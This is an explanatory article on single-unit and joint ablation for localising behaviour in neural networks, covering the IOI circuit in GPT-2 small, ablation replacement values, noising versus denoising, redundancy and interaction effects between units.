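# Single-unit and joint ablation for localising behaviour in neural networks

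## What ablation is and what it means to localise a behaviour

Ablation is a method for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A researcher disables one or more parts, runs the network on the same inputs as before and measures how its behaviour changes. The purpose is usually localisation, which means identifying which of the network's thousands or millions of parts a behaviour depends on. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes localisation as a basic goal of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks.

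Ablation is modelled on brain-lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer the function of a region from what a person or animal can no longer do after damage to it. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied the approach to image-recognition networks, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) draws the same parallel for language models. In an artificial network, the damage is exact and reversible because the researcher alters values during a single run without changing the learned weights.

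### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

Most recent ablation experiments use transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector initially encodes the token and its position, then passes through a stack of layers.

Each layer has two parts. The first consists of *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. A head working at one token assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the vector at its own token. The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and consists of *neurons*. A neuron passes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector through a fixed non-linear function. The result, called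 the neuron's activation, is a single number that scales a fixed pattern, and the layer adds the scaled pattern to the vector. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final token into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

A *unit* is any part that a researcher can ablate separately, here a neuron or an attention head. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a "neuron" is one output dimension of an attention head, though the term more commonly refers to an MLP neuron.

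Heads and MLPs add to the vector and never overwrite it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. At any depth it equals the original token code plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and within a layer the heads work in parallel and their outputs simply add up. Leaving constant terms aside, the stream at the end of the network is

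$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i + \sum_{\text{neurons}} a_j w_j$$

where $x_0$ is the token code, $h_i$ the output of head $i$, $a_j$ the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ the fixed pattern that this neuron adds.

The formula shows why the network still runs after a unit is removed. Removing a head deletes one term from a sum, and the stream still carries the other terms to later layers. If each layer received only the output of the layer before it, deleting a layer would leave the next one without input. But later heads and neurons read the stream, so removing an earlier term can change the terms they add, and the measured effect of an ablation includes those changes.

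### The indirect object task in GPT-2 small

The standard test case for this kind of work has been the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model does this, using prompts built from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. A simple procedure solves every prompt: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

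GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output and proposed a 26-head *circuit*, which is a set of units put forward as the mechanism of a behaviour. (The abstract on the conference's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads, but the full paper lists 26.) The usual notation gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

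| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the last token and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before, and where |
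| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Provide a similar signal by another route |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, where the induction heads pick it up |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

The purpose of the negative name movers is the least obvious. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, because confident wrong answers incur a high loss during training. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes them as suppressing names that earlier components have already begun to copy.

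### What goes in the unit's place

To ablate a unit is to replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. A convenient way to write this attaches a switch to each unit, as *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does for attention heads. With the switch $\xi_i$ at 1 the head works normally, and at 0 its contribution disappears. In a slightly more general form,

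$$\tilde h_i = \xi_i h_i + (1-\xi_i)\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the *replacement value*. Three choices of $r_i$ are common.

*Zero ablation* sets a unit's output to zero. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with the unit's average over a reference set of inputs, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the unit's output on a different input. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 7 on the current prompt, an average of 5 over many prompts, and an activation of 4 on another prompt. Zero ablation shifts the activation by 7, mean ablation by 2 and resample ablation by 3. Zero ablation removes both the unit's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this distinction for attention heads.

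Zero has no special status as an activation value inside a network. Wang and colleagues point out that later units may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant, in which case zeroing the earlier units removes something unrelated to the prompt. Choosing zero or mean ablation can therefore change the result. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the two methods agreed less closely in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero, than in any other model compared.

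Mean ablation requires choosing which inputs to average over. Every IOI prompt repeats one name, so an average over IOI prompts would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over similar sentences with three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each template so that the ablation preserved the grammatical role of each word position.

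Resample ablation is a form of *activation patching*, the general practice of copying internal values from one run of a model into another. Activation patching starts with a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from the clean one in some chosen respect. For IOI, the corrupted prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "John".

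Patching can go in either direction. In *noising*, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces a unit's output with its value from the corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour breaks. This is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen source. In *denoising*, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and replaces the unit's output with its value from the clean run, to see whether the behaviour returns. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, report that noising is now the default for measuring the importance of components.

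Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. Noising tests whether a value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. However, successfully denoising a late unit does not show that the unit could produce the behaviour alone. For example, the clean output of a name mover already reflects the contributions of every earlier head that fed into it, so restoring that output also restores those contributions.

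Patching in either direction detects only what differs between the two prompts. For instance, a head that raises the score of every personal name may do the same on both prompts above, in which case patching will not detect it. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an advantage if the researcher keeps it in mind, because a narrow contrast isolates one part of a task. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

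### Measuring the change

*Accuracy* is the share of prompts that the model completes correctly. If it gets 80 of 100 right before an ablation and 60 after, accuracy has fallen by 20 percentage points. The measure is easy to understand but coarse. If "Mary" leads "John" by 1.5 logits and one head contributes 1 logit of that lead, ablating the head leaves "Mary" ahead by 0.5, so accuracy on that prompt doesn't change.

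*Logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. With logits of 15 for "Mary" and 12 for "John", the difference is 3, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John". The measure reflects the lost logit in the previous example, but it isn't affected by anything that raises both names equally. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree, partly because the residual stream is a sum, so a unit's direct contribution to the logit difference is roughly additive. By contrast, they say that the same 2 extra logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. One weakness of logit difference is that it also rises when only the wrong answer's logit falls.

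*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares all the model's output probabilities before and after the intervention. For original probabilities $p$ and new ones $q$, it is $\sum p \ln(p/q)$, which is zero only when the two sets are identical. If the model gave two possible answers 90% and 10% before an ablation and 50% each after, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Any change in the probabilities makes the divergence positive, even if the model gets better at the task. This is useful for units such as the negative name movers, whose removal could raise the logit difference, but the measure also includes changes that have nothing to do with the task.

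Even an intact model's apparent performance depends on the measure. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy for the same model on the task, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name scores above every other word, not just the other name.

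### What a localisation claim asserts

Claiming that a behaviour is localised in a set of units means claiming that those units matter to the behaviour and that the remaining units do not. The first part requires *necessity*, meaning that ablating the set should damage the behaviour. The second requires *sufficiency*, meaning that the behaviour should survive when the researcher ablates the other units. This is a stricter sense of sufficiency than the one used with denoising. Neither part implies the other. A unit that every sentence depends on is necessary for the IOI task without being a mechanism for it, and a set that can do the task alone may not be necessary if a second set can also do it.

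"The other units" always means the others within some scope. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the MLPs running, so their claim compares the 26 heads with the other attention heads, not with the rest of GPT-2 small. The claim is also narrower than a list of heads suggests, because it specifies the token positions at which each head matters. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads, but the circuit includes only 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and position. The claim also concerns sentences of the IOI type, and patching results do not necessarily hold for other text.

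Single-unit and joint ablation are two ways of testing such a claim. Let $Y(S)$ be the chosen measure, say the logit difference, when the researcher ablates the set of units $S$, and let $Y(\varnothing)$ be its value in the intact model. The effect of the ablation is

$$E(S) = Y(\varnothing) - Y(S)$$

In single-unit ablation, $S$ has one member. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so ablating each one separately takes 144 ablated runs per prompt. In joint ablation, the researcher ablates two or more members of $S$ in the same run. Pairs of heads alone give 10,296 possible choices of $S$, so joint ablation nearly always requires some prior idea of which units belong together.

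According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers explore by patching components one at a time to see which may be involved, then confirm by patching many at once to check whether the proposed circuit includes everything needed for the task. To confirm a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, a property known as *circuit faithfulness*. Wang and colleagues measure it as the gap between the full model's average logit difference and the circuit's, so a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit.

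The second part of a localisation claim is therefore about joint ablation. For the IOI circuit, it concerns, among other things, the 118 heads not on the list. A researcher could ablate each of those heads separately, find no damage in any of the 118 runs, and still not know what would happen if all of them were ablated together.

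## What removing one unit can and cannot show

Researchers draw two inferences from ablating a single unit. The *positive inference* is that if ablating the unit damages the behaviour, the behaviour depends on the unit. The *null inference* is that if ablating the unit changes nothing, the behaviour does not depend on the unit. Someone who ablates the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one by one to list those a behaviour depends on uses the positive inference to include heads and the null inference to exclude them.

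If removing a unit damages a behaviour, researchers can infer that the behaviour uses the unit, provided the damage comes from losing information that the behaviour was using. When this assumption fails, the cause is mostly how the researcher ran the experiment, so better controls can often fix the problem. Inferring from a lack of damage that the behaviour doesn't use the unit is valid only if losing that unit alone would harm a behaviour that uses it. This assumption can fail because of how the network is wired, and then even a flawless ablation of one unit gives the wrong answer.

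### Damage with other causes

The value that replaces a unit's activation may itself make the output worse. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zeros can disrupt the model artificially, but averages are not always safer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which the neurons never produce. Later layers then receive an unfamiliar input, and the output may get worse for that reason alone.

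The choice of replacement value can also reverse the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models. In one of its studies, zero ablation and resample ablation led to completely conflicting conclusions about the same neurons.

A defender of the positive inference can reply that these are reasons to make it carefully, not to doubt it. The researcher can use replacement values that the unit actually takes, check that the damage appears under more than one replacement, and compare it with the damage from ablating randomly chosen units. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* shows why the last check matters. It ablated the five top-ranked components separately, then ten components drawn at random from outside the top 20. In one comparison, the worst random ablation lowered accuracy by 1.10 percentage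 points, more than ablating any of the five top-ranked components did. So a one-point drop in that setting is not evidence that a component is special.

Ablating a unit may damage a behaviour only because the processing of every sentence depends on that unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured this for whole sets of units by comparing how much ablating a task's circuit harmed that task with how much it harmed others. For circuits found by one widely used method, the difference averaged only 0.7 points under one kind of ablation and 1.6 under the other, although ablating them clearly hurt the tasks they were meant to explain. The behaviour does depend on these units, but a localisation claim is supposed to identify the mechanism of one behaviour, so the researcher must also measure the effect on other behaviours.

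### Three two-unit networks

The null inference has a deeper problem, which is easiest to see in networks small enough to check by hand. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built three such networks in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Each has two attention heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, whose outputs sum to $x$, and a fixed function that turns $x$ into the network's output. The functions use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

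In the *OR* network, either head alone can produce the full output, while in the *AND* network both heads are needed. In the *ADDER* network, the heads' contributions are added together. Each head outputs 1, except $A_2$ in the ADDER network, which outputs 1.5. Ablating a head sets its output to zero.

| Network | Output as a function of $x$ | Neither ablated | Only $A_1$ ablated | Only $A_2$ ablated | Both ablated |
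|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − $x$) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | ReLU($x$ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU($x$) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR network, ablating either head alone lowers $x$ from 2 to 1, and the output is still 1 − ReLU(0) = 1. Both single-unit effects are therefore zero. A researcher who took a zero effect to mean that the output doesn't depend on the ablated head would conclude that it depends on neither, but ablating both heads together reduces the output to 0.

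The AND network has the opposite problem. Each head has an effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2, although the network's output was only 1. The positive inference is correct for both heads, but their effects can't be read as shares of the output. The single-unit effects add up to the joint effect only in the ADDER network, where effects of 1 and 1.5 match the joint effect of 2.5. The mismatch in the other two networks is an *interaction*, meaning a part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for.

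For denoising, both heads start at their corrupted values, here zero.

| Network | Neither restored | Only $A_1$ restored | Only $A_2$ restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Ablating only $A_1$ and restoring only $A_2$ leave the network in the same state, with $A_2$ working alone. But noising measures what the output loses from the intact state, while denoising measures what it gains from the fully corrupted one. Under denoising, each head has an effect of 1 in the OR network and 0 in the AND network.

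The pattern holds for any number of heads $n \geq 2$. Noising one head leaves $n-1$ working. The output of an OR network does not change, because one working head is enough, but an AND network fails because it needs all $n$. Denoising one head leaves exactly one working, which switches on the OR network but not the AND network. In an ADDER network, noising a head that contributes $a_i$ removes $a_i$ from the output, and denoising it restores $a_i$. This gives Chen and colleagues' result that noising recovers all the members of AND and ADDER gates but not of OR gates, while denoising recovers all the members of OR and ADDER gates but not of AND gates.

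Heimersheim and Nanda had made the AND and OR part of this argument a year earlier, using an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the score of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, because losing any of them breaks the completion. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't restore the completion while "Peace" is still corrupted.

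Some search methods that use noising find part of an OR gate because they leave each apparently useless unit ablated while they test the next. Suppose the search ablates $A_1$ first. The output does not change, so $A_1$ stays ablated. Ablating $A_2$ then destroys the output, so the search keeps $A_2$. If the search had started with $A_2$, it would have kept $A_1$ instead. Either way, the resulting circuit reproduces the output perfectly but leaves out half of the mechanism.

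A unit can contribute to an output even if neither noising nor denoising it has any effect. Mueller recommends using both interventions, but a null result from both rules out a contribution only if each gate feeds the output directly, as Chen and colleagues assume. Suppose an output requires $A_3$ and at least one of $A_1$ and $A_2$. Noising $A_1$ has no effect because $A_2$ is still there. Denoising $A_1$ from the fully corrupted state has no effect because $A_3$ is missing. Neither method detects $A_1$ or, for the same reasons, $A_2$.

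### How often real networks resemble the toy ones

One argument for single-unit ablation is that real networks mostly behave like ADDERs, and Chen and colleagues provide some support for it. They labelled connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task according to whether noising, denoising or both had found them, then removed one or two connections into the same unit. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little damage, but this partly follows from the labelling, because a connection was labelled OR only if noising had missed it. The AND and ADDER comparisons are more informative. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output of the three types, so the units that single-unit ablation handles well are also the ones that matter most on this task.

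The OR connections into a given unit nearly always came from heads of the same class. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. AND connections tended to come from different classes. If this holds more widely, the units that single-unit noising misses are those whose function other units also perform.

The disagreement between noising and denoising also depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each method; in a network made only of ADDERs, the two rankings would match. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996 (1 means identical order). On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names and 0.509 when the prompts differed more. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, it fell as low as 0.15 on IOI.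 Assuming that effects add may therefore be safe when the prompts differ only slightly, but badly wrong when they differ more.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers met the same difficulty before anyone ablated a network. Mueller traces the logic of ablation to the *counterfactual theory* of causation, which tests whether C caused E by asking whether E would still have happened without C. Ablation applies this test to a unit. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is an object such that "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed", and David Lewis turned the idea into a formal theory in 1973.

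Lewis held that passing the test is sufficient for causation but not necessary. If removing the candidate removes the effect, the candidate was a cause, provided that the intervention was clean. If the effect remains, the candidate may still have been a cause.

*Overdetermination* is one way for this to happen. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. The bottle would still have broken if either rock had been missing, so by the simple test neither rock broke it. The OR network has the same structure. Mueller describes how it could arise among neurons. Two neurons both raise the activation of a third, which is already close to its ceiling when either of them is active, so ablating one of the two makes hardly any difference.

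In *preemption*, one cause produces an effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Mueller's example from language models is backup heads, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit.

If a backup unit fully replaces what is lost when the first unit is ablated, the output doesn't change, and ordinary ablation would miss both units. Mueller says that it would find the first and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup compensates partially. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that compensation is usually partial, citing an earlier measurement in which it restored about 0.7 of the original contribution. Ablating a head that contributes 1 logit would then lower the output by 0.3 logits, which underestimates the head's contribution but still shows an effect. Ablating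 the backup alone may show no effect, because the backup may do nothing in the intact network.

Measuring a unit's activation in the intact model, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the unit alone does not always reveal whether it will compensate when other units are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves this by constructing two units for which all three measurements are identical. After the researcher ablates a primary set of units, one of the two exactly replaces the lost contribution and the other remains irrelevant. The proof does not show how common such pairs are.

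Philosophers have a way to handle preemption, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains with a loan application. Alice has bad credit, but the lender rejects her for being a woman and never checks her credit. Had she been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway, so by the simple test her gender played no role. Joseph Halpern's solution is to hold part of the actual situation fixed during the test. If we keep the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check and change only her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender counts as a cause. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts a similar rule for the diagrams of firing and inhibited neurons that philosophers use to study causation. The rule removes the candidate cause but keeps whatever it was blocking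 blocked.

A researcher can apply this rule exactly in a neural network by ablating one unit while holding the backup at its value from the intact run. The backup then cannot respond, so the first unit's contribution shows in full. This does not help with overdetermination. Billy's rock also hit the bottle, so the bottle still breaks when his rock is held to its actual course. To expose an OR pair by removing causes, the researcher has to remove both.

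Mueller also describes a null result that involves no redundancy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Her survival depends on ducking, and her ducking depends on the boulder, but her survival does not depend on the boulder, since she would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, a unit in a network can have no effect on the output even though it strongly affects a later unit that the output depends on.

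A null result applies only to the quantity that the researcher measured. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, earlier researchers found an internal feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but nothing in their circuit explained where it came from. They had tested only for effects on the output. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found a chain in which features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

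Mueller answers two defences of the usual practice. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many units to search. He replies that networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, in which case the practice would systematically miss those kinds. The second is that networks are continuous, so a redundant unit will still show a small effect. He grants that this makes partial causes easier to handle, but points out that researchers usually discard effects below a threshold, so they still classify each unit as either a cause or not.

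He also concedes to the defender that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expects causes acting together to add up more often than they duplicate one another. The force of the OR example therefore depends on how much redundancy trained networks contain.

### Patching and ablation can disagree about the same unit

A single unit can even be enough to reverse a decision when a researcher patches it and seem dispensable when the researcher ablates it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that this is possible in a simplified model of the residual stream. The model chooses between two options according to the sign of a score, which is a constant plus the contributions of several units:

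$$s(x) = b + \sum_i c_i(x)$$

Suppose prompt $x_A$ has a positive score and prompt $x_B$ has a negative one. Patching unit $i$ replaces its contribution on $x_B$ with its contribution on $x_A$, so the score changes by $c_i(x_A) - c_i(x_B)$. Ablating the unit on $x_B$ removes its contribution, so the score changes by $-c_i(x_B)$. Neither change bounds the other, because the patching effect also depends on the unit's contribution on $x_A$.

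Khemais's construction works for two or more units. With three units, each contributes 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, and the constant is 0.5.

| Intervention on $x_B$ | Contributions of the three units | Score with the constant of 0.5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | Original |
| Patch any one unit | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | Flipped |
| Ablate any one unit | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | Original |
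| Ablate all three units | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | Flipped |

Patching any one of the three units flips the decision, but ablating any one does not. Khemais attributes this to redundancy, because the remaining units still support the original decision. However, the contributions here add, as in an ADDER network, and each ablation moves the score by 0.5. The null result appears only because the researcher records the decision rather than the score. A continuous measure such as logit difference would have detected all three units. The contrast between patching and ablation also depends on the replacement values, since "ablation" here means deletion, while each successful patch is itself a resample ablation with a contrasting prompt.

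Khemais looked for the same disagreement in a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task. Patching the output of its first MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases, measured on 20 pairs of prompts. Ablating that output left the model correct on 57% of inputs. The two interventions had different effects, but ablation still did substantial damage, breaking 43% of the answers.

The test on a pretrained model is smaller still. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) tested the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five pairs of IOI prompts. For each pair, he searched 364 attention heads and MLP layers to assemble a circuit of six components. He then patched all six together, ablated them together, and compared the sizes of the two effects. The sizes differed on all five pairs, by between 0.224 and 0.852 on a scale where 1 means that patching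 fully restored the clean score.

This experiment did not test the most striking part of the theorem, its claim about single units, because it patched and ablated every circuit as a group. The theory also does not predict the size of the gap between patching and ablation, so finding one confirms only that the two operations differ. Khemais calls the overall results mixed. The theorem is a sound reason not to treat patching and ablation as interchangeable, but five prompt pairs from one model cannot show how often they give different results for a single unit.

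### What each result licenses

If removing a unit changes the behaviour more than removing random units does, and the replacement value is reasonable, then the behaviour depends on that unit's activity, at least on the prompts tested and with the rest of the network intact. That is enough to justify studying the unit further. It does not show that the unit can produce the behaviour alone, that the unit matters more for this behaviour than for others, or that the size of the effect measures how much the unit contributes.

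A null result shows that the network can do without the unit, at least on the chosen measure. That is enough to justify deleting that one unit to make the model smaller, but not deleting two such units together. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating single units barely changed a model's predictions, but ablating a whole block of them did more damage than the separate effects would suggest.

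Ablating all the apparently unimportant units at once can also mislead. Suppose one OR pair raises the logit for "Mary" by 1 and another raises the logit for "John" by 1. Ablating any one of the four units changes nothing, and ablating all four leaves the logit difference unchanged because the two losses cancel. An effect appears only when one pair is ablated and the other is kept.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore uses a stricter standard, under which a component counts as unimportant on a given input only if ablating any combination of the supposedly unimportant components, fully or partially, leaves the output intact. Checking every combination is infeasible in all but very small networks (the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit alone have about 3 × 10³⁵ subsets), so the method tests random combinations.

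## How the effects of ablating several units combine

Ablating units one at a time shows the separate effect of each. Interactions between the units determine how well these effects predict the result of ablating several units together. Researchers can define these interactions exactly and, for small sets of units, measure them.

### Splitting a joint effect into parts

Let $E(S)$ again be the drop in the chosen measure when the researcher ablates the set $S$, so that $E(\varnothing)=0$. For two units $A$ and $B$, the interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the separate ones:

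$$I(AB) = E(AB) - E(A) - E(B)$$

For three units, the researcher starts from $E(ABC)$ and subtracts the joint effects of the three pairs. Each unit belongs to two pairs, so this subtracts every single-unit effect twice, and adding each one back once corrects the count:

$$I(ABC) = E(ABC) - E(AB) - E(AC) - E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)$$

The same alternation of subtracting and adding back, known as inclusion and exclusion, gives the interaction of a set of any size:

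$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, E(T)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of units in $S$, and the sum runs over every subset of $S$, including $S$ itself. For a single unit, $I(A)$ is just $E(A)$. This operation is the Möbius transform, and *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) uses it to define a "pure interaction".

The interactions of all the non-empty subsets of $S$ add up to the joint effect:

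$$E(S) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} I(T)$$

To see why, replace each $I(T)$ on the right with its definition and count how often the effect of each smaller set $R$ appears. If $R$ lacks $k$ of the units in $S$, its effect appears once for every choice of which of those $k$ units to add back, including none, with a plus sign when the number added is even and a minus sign when it is odd. For any $k$ of 1 or more, there are as many even choices as odd ones, so these terms cancel and only $E(S)$ remains. The identity is exact and holds for any network.

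Suppose that ablating three units in every combination lowers the logit difference by these amounts:

| Units ablated | Effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 | 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0 |

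The interactions add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.5, the effect of ablating all three units. Ablated alone, C has five times the effect of A or B, but A and B together account for 1.0 of the 1.5 logits, twice as much as C. A researcher who picked the two units with the largest separate effects would choose C and either A or B, and ablating that pair has an effect of only 0.6 logits.

More than half of the total, 0.8 logits, is due to A and B jointly and not to either alone. Scoring each unit separately requires a rule for dividing this joint effect between them, such as the Shapley value, and the ablation results do not determine which rule to use.

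The decomposition also tells us what a unit contributes once others are gone. The extra damage from ablating unit $u$ after the set $S$ is

$$E(S \cup \{u\}) - E(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\})$$

which is the unit's own effect plus every interaction that links it to members of $S$. In the example, ablating A costs 0.1 when B is intact and 0.9 when B is already gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this identity for the full list of output logits rather than for one measure. Its practical use is that two joint ablations give the total of all the interactions between a unit and a set, however many there are.

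Finding the individual terms takes many more ablations, one for each non-empty subset of the units. Three units have seven such subsets, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablated the three name movers and their eight backups together, the damage was 1.30, while the eleven separate effects summed to 0.67. The interactions among these heads therefore add up to 0.63. But eleven heads have 2,036 interactions, and these two figures alone are not enough to determine whether a few pairs account for the total or many larger groups do.

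### What the sign of an interaction means

The interaction is positive when the units are redundant (+1 in the OR network) and negative when one unit depends on the other's output (−1 in the AND network).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both signs in the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small, treating each whole layer as one unit. Their prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The measure was the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones, and the corrupted prompts replaced the 32 with 01. They report the interactions over 1,000 pairs of prompts:

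| MLP layers | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

Earlier research had described these layers as a chain, with most of them relying on the ones before. A pure chain would make every interaction negative, but two are positive, which indicates that layer 2 partly duplicates what layers 1 and 3 do. Under mean ablation, the effect was 0.374 for layer 1 alone, 0.517 for layer 2 alone, and 1.107 for both together, which is 24% more than the sum. Both kinds of ablation give the same sign for every pair, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the choice of replacement value.

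The interaction between two units changes sign when a researcher restores them instead of ablating them, as in the OR and AND networks. If all three units in the three-unit example start out ablated, restoring either A or B alone leaves the other two ablated and recovers 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 logits. Restoring both A and B recovers 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so their interaction is 1.0 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. Restoring C alone recovers only 0.5, so the ranking also reverses, with A and B ahead of C.

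Switching from ablation to restoration simply reverses the sign of the interaction when only two units are involved, but not always when there are more. In an OR network with three redundant units, ablation gives no pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction of +1, because the output changes only when all three units are ablated. Restoration gives −1 for each pair and +1 for the three-way interaction. A report of an interaction among three or more units is therefore hard to interpret unless it states whether the researcher ablated or restored them and what state the other units were in.

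A positive interaction also does not prove that two units do the same job. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions between the four S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit and two other groups of heads, again over 1,000 prompt pairs. All 36 interactions with duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads were negative, as expected, since the S-inhibition heads use signals from those heads. All eight interactions with the two negative name movers were positive, although those heads do a very different job from the S-inhibition heads.

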